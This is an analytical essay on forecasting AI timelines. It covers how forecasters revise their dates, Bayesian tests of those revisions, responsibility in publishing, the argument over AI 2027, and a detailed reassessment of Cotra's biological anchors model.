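Some participants changed their forecasts by more than these averages suggest. 15% raised their forecast by more than one level, and 11% lowered theirs by that much. A panel's average can therefore stay steady while many of its members change their minds, so a steady average doesn't show that they revise well.

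The panel also forecast when AGI would arrive. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that does at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a professional in the top 10%, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050. Ignoring this condition makes the forecast seem earlier than it is. The overall chance by 2050 is only 40% (80% × 50%), and it doesn't reach 50% until roughly the late 2050s.

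The experts' short-range forecast soon looked too low. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That implies doubling about every seven months, which was METR's original long-run rate, although METR had already reported much faster growth since 2023. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Claude Mythos.

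### Good revision and drift

Forecasters can also change their dates because the people around them have changed theirs. The podcaster Robert Wiblin (2026) recounts that short timelines spread through the AI world in early 2025, after the first reasoning models came out, and that by the end of the year timelines were longer than they had been before those models. He asks how much of this was due to mood, how much to confusion, and how much to surprising research.

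Dated records help show why a forecast changed. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a history of its authors' medians for AGI, with reasons where they could remember them. Lifland's median moved from 2050 in July 2022 to 2038 in January 2024, and he writes that he forgets exactly why. By mid-2024 it was 2035, which he thinks was partly because he had spent time around people with shorter timelines. Few forecasters would admit to that influence, and without a written record Lifland might not have noticed it.

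The record of a forecast can become unclear within a few months. The April 2026 update gives the forecasters' previous medians as late 2029 and early 2032, while the December post gives 2030 and mid-2032. The difference is small, but anyone measuring the April revision needs to know which medians to start from.

The record should also keep a model's output separate from its author's opinion. In December 2025, with Lifland's inputs, the model gave late 2030 for an Automated Coder, and he added over a year and a half for errors he might have missed and a possible shortage of training data. In August 2026, his colleague Brendan Halstead thought the model's 70% chance by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%. If they had published only the final figures, readers couldn't have told whether a later change came from new data or from a smaller allowance for error.

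A useful explanation of a revision identifies the mistake and its size. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* does this well. Its author had expected time horizons on software tasks that are easy and inexpensive to check to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, and now thinks they are about 20 times as long. A year earlier, he had revised his forecast toward slower progress because, according to Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he had thought unusually fast progress in 2025 quite likely and it hadn't happened.

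Forecasters can guard against inventing reasons afterwards by stating in advance what would change their minds. In December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that he would expect AI sooner if AI revenue grew fourfold or more in 2026, and later if it only doubled. In April 2026 the group noted that Anthropic's annualised revenue was still growing tenfold a year, so Kokotajlo's move to earlier dates fitted a rule he had already published. He hadn't said how far he would move, though, so he could still choose the size of the change afterwards.

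A pilot survey by METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute came closer to estimating how much to revise a forecast. It asked 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters how much they would expect AI progress to accelerate if they saw various hypothetical results.

Putting numbers on triggers also lets a forecaster check that the numbers are consistent. Suppose someone gives a milestone a 40% chance of being reached by the end of 2028. They think there is a 30% chance that the next assessment of an AI company will find a large speed-up, and they would raise their forecast to 68% if it does. If it doesn't, they should lower their forecast to 28%, because 0.3 × 68% + 0.7 × 28% = 40%. If they would stay at 40% instead, the average of their possible future forecasts would be 48.4%, and that should be their forecast today.

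### Testing a series of revisions

This check is an example of a general rule. If *p*₀ is a rational forecaster's probability now and *p*₁ is their probability after the next piece of evidence, then

E[*p*₁] = *p*₀

E means the average over all possible results, weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks each one is. A forecaster who expects, on average, to be more confident next month has a reason to be more confident now.

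Kokotajlo came close to breaking this rule in December 2025. He wrote that he had private information pointing to somewhat shorter timelines, and that he expected to shorten his own in one to three months. If he expected them to shorten on average, he should have shortened them immediately. But a forecaster can follow the rule and still think one direction is more likely, as long as a less likely move the other way would be large enough to balance it.

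This balance is normal in AI timelines. Suppose AGI has the same chance of arriving every year, about 3.4%, so that the median is always 20 years away. The chance that it arrives within 20 years is 50%, but after a year without AGI, the chance that it arrives by the original date falls to 48.2%. The forecaster can be 96.6% sure of that small fall, which exactly balances the 3.4% chance of a jump to 100%. A forecaster whose median slips by a year every year may therefore be rational.

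The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin turned the rule into a test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021). They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in a forecaster's probability, and uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, average movement equals the average fall in uncertainty.

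The proof for one revision takes two lines. Since E[*p*₁] = *p*₀,

E[(*p*₁ − *p*₀)²] = E[*p*₁²] − *p*₀²

*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) − E[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] = E[*p*₁²] − *p*₀²

Movement and the fall in uncertainty can each be added up over several revisions. Movement that exceeds the fall in uncertainty on average suggests that the forecaster overreacts to news or responds to noise, while too little movement suggests that they cling to old views.

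A hypothetical forecaster gives an event a 50% chance, then 30%, then 50% again, then 70%. Each change is 0.2, so the movement, which is the sum of the squared changes, is 3 × 0.2² = 0.12. Uncertainty falls from 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, a reduction of 0.04, which is a third of the movement.

This doesn't prove that the forecaster did anything wrong, because a rational forecaster could easily follow the same path. Suppose each piece of evidence is equally likely to move the forecast up or down, by 10 points if the forecast is at 10% or 90% and by 20 points otherwise. The path 50, 30, 50, 70 then has a one-in-eight chance. Half of all paths, including this one, return to 50% after two steps, with a movement of 0.12 and a reduction in uncertainty of 0.04. The other half pass through 10% or 90%, with a movement of 0.09 and an average reduction of 0.17. Across all paths, movement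 and reduction both average 0.105, as the theory requires.

The test needs many forecasts of events with separate causes. Three authors who revise their dates after the same METR report provide little more evidence than one. The test also needs the probability, at every revision, of a fixed event such as the arrival of an Automated Coder by the end of 2028. A list of medians doesn't include these probabilities.

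Revising a forecast does not always make the forecaster more certain. When someone asked whether another year of data would narrow the range of arrival dates for an Automated Coder, the AI Futures Project replied that it should on average, but that the range could easily widen. If AI seems further off, the probability spreads over more years.

### Responsiveness or instability

The reversals of 2025 and 2026 look reasonable when taken in order. The group found errors and moved its dates later. Then time horizons grew faster than it expected, coding agents began to earn billions of dollars, and METR found a speed-up at Anthropic that was very unlikely under the group's model. Each time, the group published its reasons and admitted when its model had failed. A forecaster who kept the same date throughout would have ignored much of the evidence.

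On a less favourable reading, the dates moved because the method was unstable. Changes to the model caused the biggest delay, and the largest part of that delay came from lowering its estimate of how much AI helps with research. By November 2026, the model had underestimated that help. Lifland and colleagues now calculate that AI's contribution is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. The group corrected real errors, but those errors may have partly cancelled out others that nobody had found.

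Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the November revision came too late. He argues on his blog, thezvi, that anyone who made a major change after METR's report had already made a mistake, because AI companies had been describing the same acceleration for months. Six weeks before the report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x. Mowshowitz also thinks some people then revised too far. In a post on the reactions, he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

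He is probably right that the group gave the companies' statements too little weight, but a surprise alone can't show that. A group that tracks dozens of measures will regularly see things happen that had only a 4% chance. It was also sensible to discount claims from companies that benefit from them until an outside organisation had looked at the evidence.

Outsiders still can't check the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who said the report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra of METR agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence. The OpenAI and Google data that Naam relies on are also less dramatic. Two or three years is a large revision to base mainly on evidence from one company.

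Both readings seem partly right. New evidence in 2026 justified moving the dates earlier, but the changes were large partly because a few poorly measured inputs can move the model's date by decades. The direction of the latest revision deserves more weight than the year 2027.

A model with 33 adjustable inputs can fit almost any outcome after the fact. If progress slows, forecasters can assume that new ideas are harder to find, and if it speeds up, they can assume that AI has better research taste. Each revised version will then match the past, so its good fit is no evidence that its next forecast is right. People could tell that the August model had failed because it had nearly ruled out a high speed-up, giving it less than a 4% chance.

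The group could test the November version the same way by leaving it unchanged and publishing its predicted speed-up every few months, beside the prediction of a simple rule such as "no further acceleration". The dates alone will take longer to judge. The filtered model gives a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive by about the end of February 2027. If none has arrived by then, a reader who had put equal trust in this model and one that gave a 5% chance should favour the slower model, but only by 1.9 to one.

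## Publishing and using forecasts responsibly

Those odds would be the same if one of the two models belonged to a company trying to raise money. One can therefore object that responsibility shouldn't be a criterion for judging a forecast, because whether someone acted responsibly in publishing it doesn't change what the evidence supports.

Most readers of AI forecasts have to take much of the evidence on trust, so a forecaster's interests affect how much they can learn from the forecast. Those interests don't determine whether the forecast is true, and a reader who has all the data and can rerun the model can judge its validity without considering them.

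A forecaster's conflict of interest is a reason to give a forecast less weight, but not to believe the opposite. Suppose a reader gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving within two years, and a company that is raising money announces that AGI will arrive by then. The reader thinks the company would be 90% likely to say so if it were true and 80% likely if it weren't. The announcement should raise the reader's probability only to 22%. An assessor with nothing to gain might be 60% likely to make the same announcement if it were true and 10% likely if it weren't. In that case, the announcement should raise the reader's probability from 20% to 60%.

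### How much evidence is enough

Philosophers of science have another reply, the argument from inductive risk, which is the risk of being wrong when a conclusion goes beyond the evidence. Richard Rudner pointed out in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis. Scientists who accept one must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want much more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

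Heather Douglas argued in *Inductive risk and values in science* (2000) that such decisions come up throughout a study, not just at the end. Her main example is a 1978 experiment in which researchers gave rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant, for two years and then examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups examined the same slides and came to different conclusions about how many rats had cancer. Counting doubtful slides as cancerous may lead to needlessly strict rules, while counting them as healthy may lead to lax ones. METR's graders face a similar choice when they decide whether an AI system's work is "borderline above the bar".

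Jeffrey (1956) gave the best answer to Rudner in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*. Suppose tests make it very probable that a batch of polio vaccine is safe. That may be enough for a vet who wants to vaccinate pet monkeys, but not for a doctor who wants to vaccinate children. A scientist who declares the batch safe or unsafe will serve one of them badly. Jeffrey concluded that scientists should state the probability and let each user weigh the consequences of being wrong. Forecasters who give a probability for every date on a timeline already follow his advice.

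Rudner had anticipated this answer. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 70% has accepted the hypothesis that 70% is the right figure, and so has still judged the evidence for it good enough. Jeffrey replied that scientists needn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, though he admitted the objection was weighty. Douglas sides with Rudner in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*. She says an estimate of uncertainty can itself be wrong, so someone still has to judge whether it is reliable enough to use.

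Rudner and Douglas are right that a forecaster has to decide when to stop checking, and that the decision should depend on how people will use the result. After outsiders checked the AI 2027 model and its code was corrected, its probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell by almost half. The more spending or legislation that might depend on the original figure, the stronger the case for having outsiders check it before publication. But the stakes didn't affect which of the two figures was better.

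Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025) criticise this argument in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*. They argue that using social values to set standards of evidence invites wishful thinking and can end scientific debates too early. For example, an investor with billions in data centres might ask for very little evidence that progress will continue and a great deal that it will slow. Douglas's rule against this is that values may help decide how much evidence a claim needs but may never replace evidence. Uygun Tunç and Tunç doubt that anyone can keep the two roles apart.

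Forecasters can keep their estimates separate from the costs of error better than most scientists can, because their main result is already a number that those costs shouldn't affect. However, *Making Uncertainties Explicit*, a chapter on Jeffrey's ideal of reporting probabilities and leaving decisions to others, finds that the ideal works only if choices of method add little further uncertainty and nobody is likely to manipulate or misunderstand the stated probabilities. The chapter concludes that climate science doesn't meet these conditions. AI forecasting is further from meeting them, since a single doubtful input can move a forecast date by decades and newspapers have mistaken modes for medians.

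### The probability and the choices around it

A forecaster might give a 5% chance that, by the end of 2028, a public AI system will be able to guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. The possible harm is a good reason to choose this *target* over an easier one, such as a score on a biology exam, and to set a low *threshold* for raising the alarm, perhaps 3% instead of 50%.

Wording also matters. "Unlikely by 2028" and "a one-in-twenty chance by 2028" are both fair descriptions of 5%, but an official would probably set the first aside and might act on the second. Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that advisers can't avoid value judgments when they communicate results to policymakers. The forecaster should give the number and then explain why such a small probability matters.

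The consequences of error matter most directly when deciding when to publish a forecast. Publishing now may cause a false alarm, while waiting six months for a better experiment may leave a health ministry too little time to prepare. A forecaster who thinks delay is the worse mistake can publish early and say that the evidence is weak.

None of these decisions justifies changing a forecast from 5% to 15%. *A (Consequence-Oriented) critique of the argument from inductive risk* goes further and argues that individual scientists shouldn't weigh social consequences at all, because this would require them to frame social decisions and assess all their effects. That is too strict for forecasters, because a forecaster who ignores the consequences still has to choose the target and the wording.

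### How a forecast moves its own outcome

Publishing a forecast can also change the outcome. Forecasts of rapid progress attract money and talent that speed AI progress up. These forecasts also make regulation seem more urgent, as Sarma and colleagues point out, and regulation may slow AI progress down. Forecasts of slow progress can discourage investment or make governments complacent.

Moore's law is the clearest case of a forecast that came true partly because people planned around it. If a chipmaker expects its rivals to double the number of transistors on a chip in two years, a design that takes three will be out of date when it goes on sale. The chipmaker, its rivals and the companies that supply their machines therefore all budget for two years. In 1994 the American industry association made the law the baseline of its technology roadmap, which helped companies and governments plan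 their research together. Gordon Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy" and explained that companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep pace with it.

METR's time-horizon chart may be starting to work the same way. The Indian Express reported in April 2026 that AI companies were competing to beat one another's time horizons, that investors were studying the chart for signs of a slowdown, and that chief executives had changed their strategies because AI might one day replace whole departments. The newspaper also linked the chart to the hundreds of billions of dollars companies had spent on data centres and chips. Nobody has measured how much of that spending the chart caused, and AI companies' revenue was growing several-fold a year, which would have attracted investors anyway. The chart's influence on how companies compete is easier to believe, because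 a better score on a famous chart is good publicity.

When a forecast becomes a target, it can also distort the measurement. Chipmakers aiming for Moore's law had to put more transistors on their chips, but AI companies aiming for a longer time horizon can get one partly by training on the kinds of task that METR uses, without improving their systems as much at other work. Measured time horizons would then grow as forecast without the expected effects on the economy.

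In principle, a forecaster can allow for the effect of publication. Let *G*(*p*) be the probability that an event will happen if the forecaster publishes the probability *p*. The published forecast is correct when

*p* = *G*(*p*)

Suppose AGI has a 20% chance of arriving by some date if nobody publishes a forecast, and publishing a forecast of *p* attracts enough investment to add a fifth of *p* to that chance. The chance after publication is then *G*(*p*) = 0.20 + 0.2*p*. Publishing 20% would raise the chance to 24%, so the forecast would be too low. Publishing 25% would raise it to 25%, which matches the forecast.

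Publishing a warning can instead make the event less likely. If an accident has a 30% chance and publishing *p* leads to precautions that cut the chance by half of *p*, then *G*(*p*) = 0.30 − 0.5*p*. Publishing 30% brings the chance down to 15%, while publishing 20% brings it down to 20%, so 20% is the correct forecast. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a correct public forecast always exists if people's reactions change smoothly with it, but nobody knows *G* for AI.

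Because forecasts can influence outcomes, track records are also harder to interpret. If a warning leads a government to prevent an accident, the forecaster's score gets worse even though the warning helped. If an early date for AGI attracts enough investment to make it come true, the forecaster only partly deserves the good score. Forecasters can avoid the first problem by stating a condition, such as "30% if nobody takes new precautions", so that the forecast isn't scored if the government acts.

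### The argument over AI 2027

Soon after the AI 2027 scenario came out in April 2025, Saffron Huang, who works on the effects of AI on society, criticized it in Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted* for making one future seem inevitable. The scenario advertises its authors' forecasting credentials and tells a smooth story with dates, but puts the statement that they hope it won't happen in a footnote. Huang wanted them to identify the points where people could change course. A friend of hers who worked in AI safety had found the scenario discouraging. Huang also objected to drawing one definite line through a graph and then saying that the uncertainty around it is very wide, because readers will remember the line.

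Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the authors didn't want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy but didn't expect to have that much influence. He said they would publish a hopeful vision and policy proposals later, which would make more sense to people who understood where things were heading by default. He also preferred a broad public conversation to asking a few powerful people to use their influence. Huang thought Kokotajlo underrated his own influence and asked why the group hadn't waited to publish everything together.

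Huang was right about the influence. Eli Lifland told AXRP that the reaction was around the 90th percentile of what he had expected. The group did publish a plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, but more than a year after the scenario.

The criticism that the scenario treats its outcome as inevitable is only half right, because it has two endings, and which one happens depends on whether a committee votes to slow down. But hardly any reader will ever sit on such a committee, and as Huang says, this leaves the choice to a handful of people.

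Academic critics make a broader version of the charge. *Creating certainty where there is none* (Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat, 2025) examined 31 texts by prominent technology commentators, most from the year after ChatGPT's release, and concluded that both enthusiasts and people who fear catastrophe make assumptions about time that leave less room for democratic decisions. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. It calls for regulators to pay more attention to how companies build and use AI now, and to the power of the largest companies. These reviews can show how people argue, but not whether laws against present harms would have passed if nobody had talked about catastrophe.

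Scenarios with specific dates may also encourage a race to build AI. In AI 2027, the United States and China both set up zones where robots can build factories freely, partly because each fears falling behind. AI 2027 presents this as a warning, but an official in either country could read it as advice to start first. Anyone who believes that a rival will have superintelligence in two years has a reason to skip a safety test that takes six months.

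The case for speaking up is that the people who can see a danger may be the only ones able to warn of it. Douglas gives the example of the first nuclear test in 1945. Several physicists realised that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Hans Bethe calculated that the chance was negligible. Hardly anyone outside Los Alamos could have thought of the question, let alone answered it. People who work with unreleased AI models are in a similar position. If they expect disaster and keep quiet, everyone else will plan without that warning.

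Worried forecasters would do little to slow a race to AGI by keeping quiet, because leaders of AI companies already tell the public that AGI is a few years away. If these forecasters stopped publishing, people would hear early dates mainly from those who profit from them. That is a good reason to publish, though it doesn't determine how to present the warning.

The title of AI 2027 misled some readers. Lifland thinks it contributed to people focusing on the arrival date more than the authors had expected. Some fixated on exactly 2027, or were annoyed to learn that it wasn't the authors' median. He still thinks many people moved in the right direction, towards believing that AGI could come soon, and that newcomers to AI safety now have a clearer idea of the danger. He was disappointed that so few people wrote good alternative scenarios, which might have made AI 2027 look less like the only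 possible future.

By January 2026 the misreadings were common enough that the AI Futures Project published its clarification. Several newspapers had confused modes with medians and implied that the group was once confident about 2027. The business magazine Inc reported in a headline that an expert had predicted AI would end humanity that year, though even in the scenario's worse ending this doesn't happen until 2030. Newspapers also attributed the dates on the group's website to Kokotajlo, although the site said they came from Lifland's inputs.

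The group admitted it was partly to blame because it hadn't displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently. It added a paragraph about uncertainty to the scenario's foreword and made Kokotajlo's inputs the default on the website.

Douglas argues in *Values in Science* that people whose statements carry authority have a duty not to make them recklessly or negligently. By that standard, the newspapers were responsible for ignoring a label next to a graph. The authors were also responsible for the title, because anyone could have foreseen that far more people would see the year 2027 than would read a footnote about the median. They issued prompt, specific corrections once they saw the new articles, but by then the title had been in circulation for nine months.

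### What to ask of a forecaster

Readers should first find out who paid for the forecast and for the data behind it. For example, according to Sarma and colleagues, OpenAI funded the development of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems weren't told, and the arrangement became public only on the day OpenAI announced its model o3's impressive score. Access to the solutions doesn't prove that OpenAI trained o3 on them, but forecasters who raised their estimates that day needed to know about the arrangement, as did the mathematicians when they decided whether to take part.

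Meta provided another example in 2025, when it entered a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in LM Arena, a public ranking of chatbots. The version it released to the public was substantially different, so anyone who used the ranking to forecast the public model's capabilities was relying on another model's score.

Forecasters can have interests that aren't financial. METR gets most of its funding from philanthropists, but it shares an office building with the AI Futures Project and other groups that worry about AI. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies move in the same social circles, which can lead them to make the same mistakes. Forecasters can disclose such ties, but readers also need forecasts from people outside those circles.

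Forecasters should state their uncertainty honestly and prominently. If the press is likely to print one year, forecasters can put a range in the title or first sentence and say whether any single year is a mode or a median. They should also say how thoroughly the model has been checked, because a probability from untested code deserves less weight than the same probability from code that outsiders have searched for errors.

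Readers also need access to the evidence, but some evidence is dangerous to publish. A forecast about AI and biological weapons can give the probability, the type of test and the result without printing the steps that the AI system got right. But a company can call evidence hazardous when it is only embarrassing or commercially valuable. An independent reviewer who sees everything should therefore decide what to remove, or at least report how much the removed material matters, as METR did with its assessment of Anthropic.

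Forecasts are more useful to governments when they show how policy would change the outcome. Sarma and colleagues suggest that officials neglect forecasts partly because knowing that an event has a 20% chance of happening doesn't help them much in judging whether a policy would change that chance. Suppose a forecaster gives a serious AI accident a 20% chance under present rules and a 12% chance if companies must let outsiders test their models first. An official can then compare the eight-point difference with the cost of the tests. Forecasts like this also partly answer Huang's complaint, because readers can see that the future depends on a choice.

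Finally, the people a mistake would harm should have a say in forecasting. If a government wrongly expects AI to replace most office work by 2030, students may abandon careers that would have lasted. If it wrongly expects nothing to happen, workers may lose their jobs before anyone has set up retraining or better unemployment insurance, which take years to arrange. Strict rules that come too early can favour large companies over start-ups that can't afford to comply. Students, workers and small companies can tell forecasters which events they need forecasts of and which mistakes would hurt them most, even though they can't supply the probabilities.

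### When a 5% chance is enough

Users of a forecast have to decide how likely an event must be before they prepare for it. Suppose preparation costs 1 unit, and would completely avert a loss of 20. If the probability of the loss is *p*, preparation is worthwhile on average when

20*p* > 1, or *p* > 5%

| Chance of the loss | Expected loss without preparation | Cost of preparation |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4 | 1 |
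| 5% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 2 | 1 |
| 50% | 10 | 1 |

A government can therefore think AGI probably won't arrive by 2030 and still be right to prepare for it. The threshold rises if preparation works less well. If preparation averts only half the loss, the chance of AGI by 2030 has to exceed 10%.

Sarma and colleagues apply this kind of reasoning to security. They advise governments to plan for the earlier plausible dates when building the capacity to test AI for dangerous abilities, because being caught unprepared would be much worse than building it too soon. Governments can plan for an early date without believing it is the most likely one.

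Forecasters misuse this reasoning when they apply it to the probability. Suppose the evidence supports a 2% chance of a loss of 20, but a forecaster publishes 10% because the danger is so serious. The government calculates an expected loss of 2 and spends 1 to avert it. The true expected loss was 0.4, so the government wastes 0.6 on average. The loss of 20 already includes the seriousness of the danger, so the forecaster has counted it twice. Multiplying the probability by five affects the decision in the same way as raising the loss from 20 to 100 without disclosing it.

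Exaggeration does harm even when some preparation is justified. As with Jeffrey's vaccine, a number adjusted to suit one decision misleads people who are making another. Suppose the true chance is 10% and the forecaster says 50%. The government would have bought the preparation that costs 1 anyway. But it may now consider relying instead on a much harsher measure that costs 6 and would avert the same loss of 20. That measure is worthwhile only above 30%. At the true probability, the government would spend 6 to avert an expected loss of 2.

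A company that publishes a forecast of 1% when its real estimate is 10%, to avoid regulation, misuses the reasoning in the same way. Exaggerating how soon AI will arrive can also increase the danger by persuading companies they have no time for safety tests.

Even when forecasters report probabilities honestly, a large enough loss can seem to justify any preparation. If the loss is 20,000 instead of 20, preparation that costs 1 becomes worthwhile at a probability of 0.005%, and no AI forecaster can reliably tell 0.005% from a tenth of that. Sarma and colleagues warn that people can defend almost any precaution by pointing to a remote catastrophe, while the drawbacks, such as research that nobody starts, are hard to see. The estimated loss and the claim that the preparation would work therefore need as much scrutiny as the probability.

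A forecaster who believes the chance is 2% and still wants the government to prepare can honestly argue that the loss would be greater than 20, or that the preparation would be useful even if AGI came late, as trained inspectors and better tests probably would be. Officials can examine and reject those claims, but they can't correct for an exaggerated probability if they don't know it's exaggerated.

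## A full assessment of one forecast: biological anchors, 2020 to 2026

Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report suits a full assessment because she published her probabilities with the inputs behind them and her doubts about those inputs. She wrote it between May 2019 and July 2020 at Open Philanthropy, a large foundation that funds AI safety work, and posted a draft in September 2020. Nobody can score its dates yet, because transformative AI hasn't arrived and the median forecast was around 2050. But the dates depend on predictions about spending, hardware and algorithms, which readers can already compare with six years of data.

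### The anchors

Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains that Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a "transformative model" with 2020 methods, and then when an AI developer could afford that much.

To estimate the requirement, she treated the human brain as proof that a finite amount of computation can produce general intelligence. There are several ways to count the computation behind a brain, so she used six anchors and weighted each.

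| Anchor | Basis | Operations needed | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A network with the brain's processing power, feedback within 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | The same power, with one parameter for each byte of the human genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | As for short horizon, feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
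| Long horizon | As for short horizon, feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The other 10% of the weight covered the possibility that every anchor was much too low. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ arithmetic operations to train, so even the lifetime anchor was 100,000 times higher than that. The evolution figure was calculated by assuming that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time, each with the computing power of a nematode worm.

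For the three horizon anchors, the requirement is

*C* = *F* × *D* × *H*

*F* is the number of operations the model performs for each second of experience, which Cotra set near the brain's. *D* is the number of training examples. *H* is the *effective horizon length*, which is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. *H* is about a second for a model that predicts the next word, but it might be years for one that had to learn to run a company by running companies. Cotra considered *H* the largest source of uncertainty in the report.

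The computation a developer can afford in year *t*, measured in 2020 terms, is

*A*(*t*) = spending × operations per dollar × gain from better algorithms since 2020

Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years and that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. She also assumed that, from 2025, developers would double their spending on the largest training run every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. She capped the gains from hardware and algorithms.

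The probability that a transformative model is affordable by year *t* is the weighted sum

*F*(*t*) = *w*₁P(*C*₁ ≤ *A*(*t*)) + … + *w*₆P(*C*₆ ≤ *A*(*t*))

This came to 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 so as not to suggest too much precision.

### A simplified calculation

Take the medium-horizon anchor, 3 × 10³⁴ operations, and suppose a company can spend $1 billion on a training run in 2025. Cotra estimated that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ operations in 2020. After two halvings of the price it buys 4 × 10¹⁷, so the company gets 4 × 10²⁶ operations. Algorithms have also become four times as efficient, which makes these worth 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations with 2020 methods. The remaining gap is

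(3 × 10³⁴)/(1.6 × 10²⁷) ≈ 1.9 × 10⁷, or 24.2 doublings

Spending adds half a doubling a year, and hardware and algorithms add 0.4 each:

24.2/(0.5 + 0.4 + 0.4) ≈ 18.6 years

The company can therefore afford the training run in about 2044. The same arithmetic gives 2027 for the lifetime anchor and 2060 for the evolution anchor. The two requirements differ by a factor of ten trillion, but the dates are only 33 years apart, because each factor of ten adds about two and a half years. The full model gives later dates partly because of its ceilings. The 2044 training run in this example would cost about $630 billion, well over 1% of today's American GDP.

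### What "transformative" meant

Cotra defined a transformative model as a single AI model whose many copies would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. She also gave a more exact definition in terms of world economic output. Under either definition, observers might need years to agree that such a model had arrived.

The model also forecasts when someone could afford the training run, which could be some time before anyone does the training and puts the result to use. A reader who took 2052 as the date of economic upheaval was adding the assumption that these steps would follow quickly.

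More seriously, the definition barely affects the calculation. Epoch AI's guide suggests that Cotra would probably have used the same anchors with a somewhat different definition. If so, the report forecasts only when developers can afford training runs on the scale of a brain or of evolution, and the link to an industrial revolution is a separate claim. Others changed the target when they retold the forecast. Holden Karnofsky, a senior figure at the foundation, focused in Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI* on AI that can automate all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology.

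Parts of the forecast can still be tested. *Takeoff speeds update* (2025) estimated that the leading systems of late 2024 had used the equivalent of about 10²⁷ operations, a figure that was growing about twelvefold a year. Two more years at that rate gives about 10²⁹, which is more than the central value of 10²⁸ for the lifetime anchor, the lowest of the anchors. Nothing like an industrial revolution has followed so far. This is fairly good evidence against that central value, although the two estimates may not use the same baseline for algorithms. The higher anchors, which carry most of the forecast's weight, remain untested.

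### Thirty per cent a year or two hundred

The writer Scott Alexander compared Cotra's inputs with what had actually happened in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026). He judged that she had been close on spending and hardware prices but far too low on algorithmic progress. She had assumed algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 200%.

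Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained six image-recognition models released between 2012 and 2019. They measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, the best model of 2012. The amount fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower halving time of two to three years. She reasoned that many researchers could work directly on a simple benchmark, but nobody could yet measure progress towards a transformative model, and such a model might also need advances on several separate problems.

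The table repeats the simplified calculation for the medium anchor with three rates of algorithmic progress, each applied from 2020.

| Rate of algorithmic progress | Computation needed halves every | Affordable in |
|---|---|---|
| 32% a year (Cotra's assumption) | 30 months | 2044 |
| 68% a year (her source, unadjusted) | 16 months | 2039 |
| 200% a year (Alexander's figure) | 7.6 months | 2032 |

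Cotra's adjustment therefore accounts for about five years of the difference, and her choice of source accounts for the rest. Alexander explains that the measured speed of algorithmic progress varies about tenfold depending on the task. Matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already made the simplest improvements, while the most advanced models still had a lot of room to improve.

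A careful reader could have found this weakness in 2020. Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model, and that there was "massive room for judgment" in her adjustment. Hernandez and Brown had found faster progress for some language models and some reinforcement learning systems. Using those rates in the model would have moved the date by years.

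Alexander's verdict on spending seems generous. *Takeoff speeds update* reports that companies were spending about 2.5 times as much each year, while Cotra assumed growth of only 1.4 times a year after 2025. But the faster growth has little effect on the forecast date, because spending has a ceiling of 1% of American GDP, now about $300 billion. Starting from $1 billion in 2025, spending would reach that ceiling in six years at the faster rate and sixteen at the slower one. After that, only better hardware and algorithms can bring the date closer. With Cotra's assumptions about those two, the medium anchor becomes affordable around 2045 at either rate.

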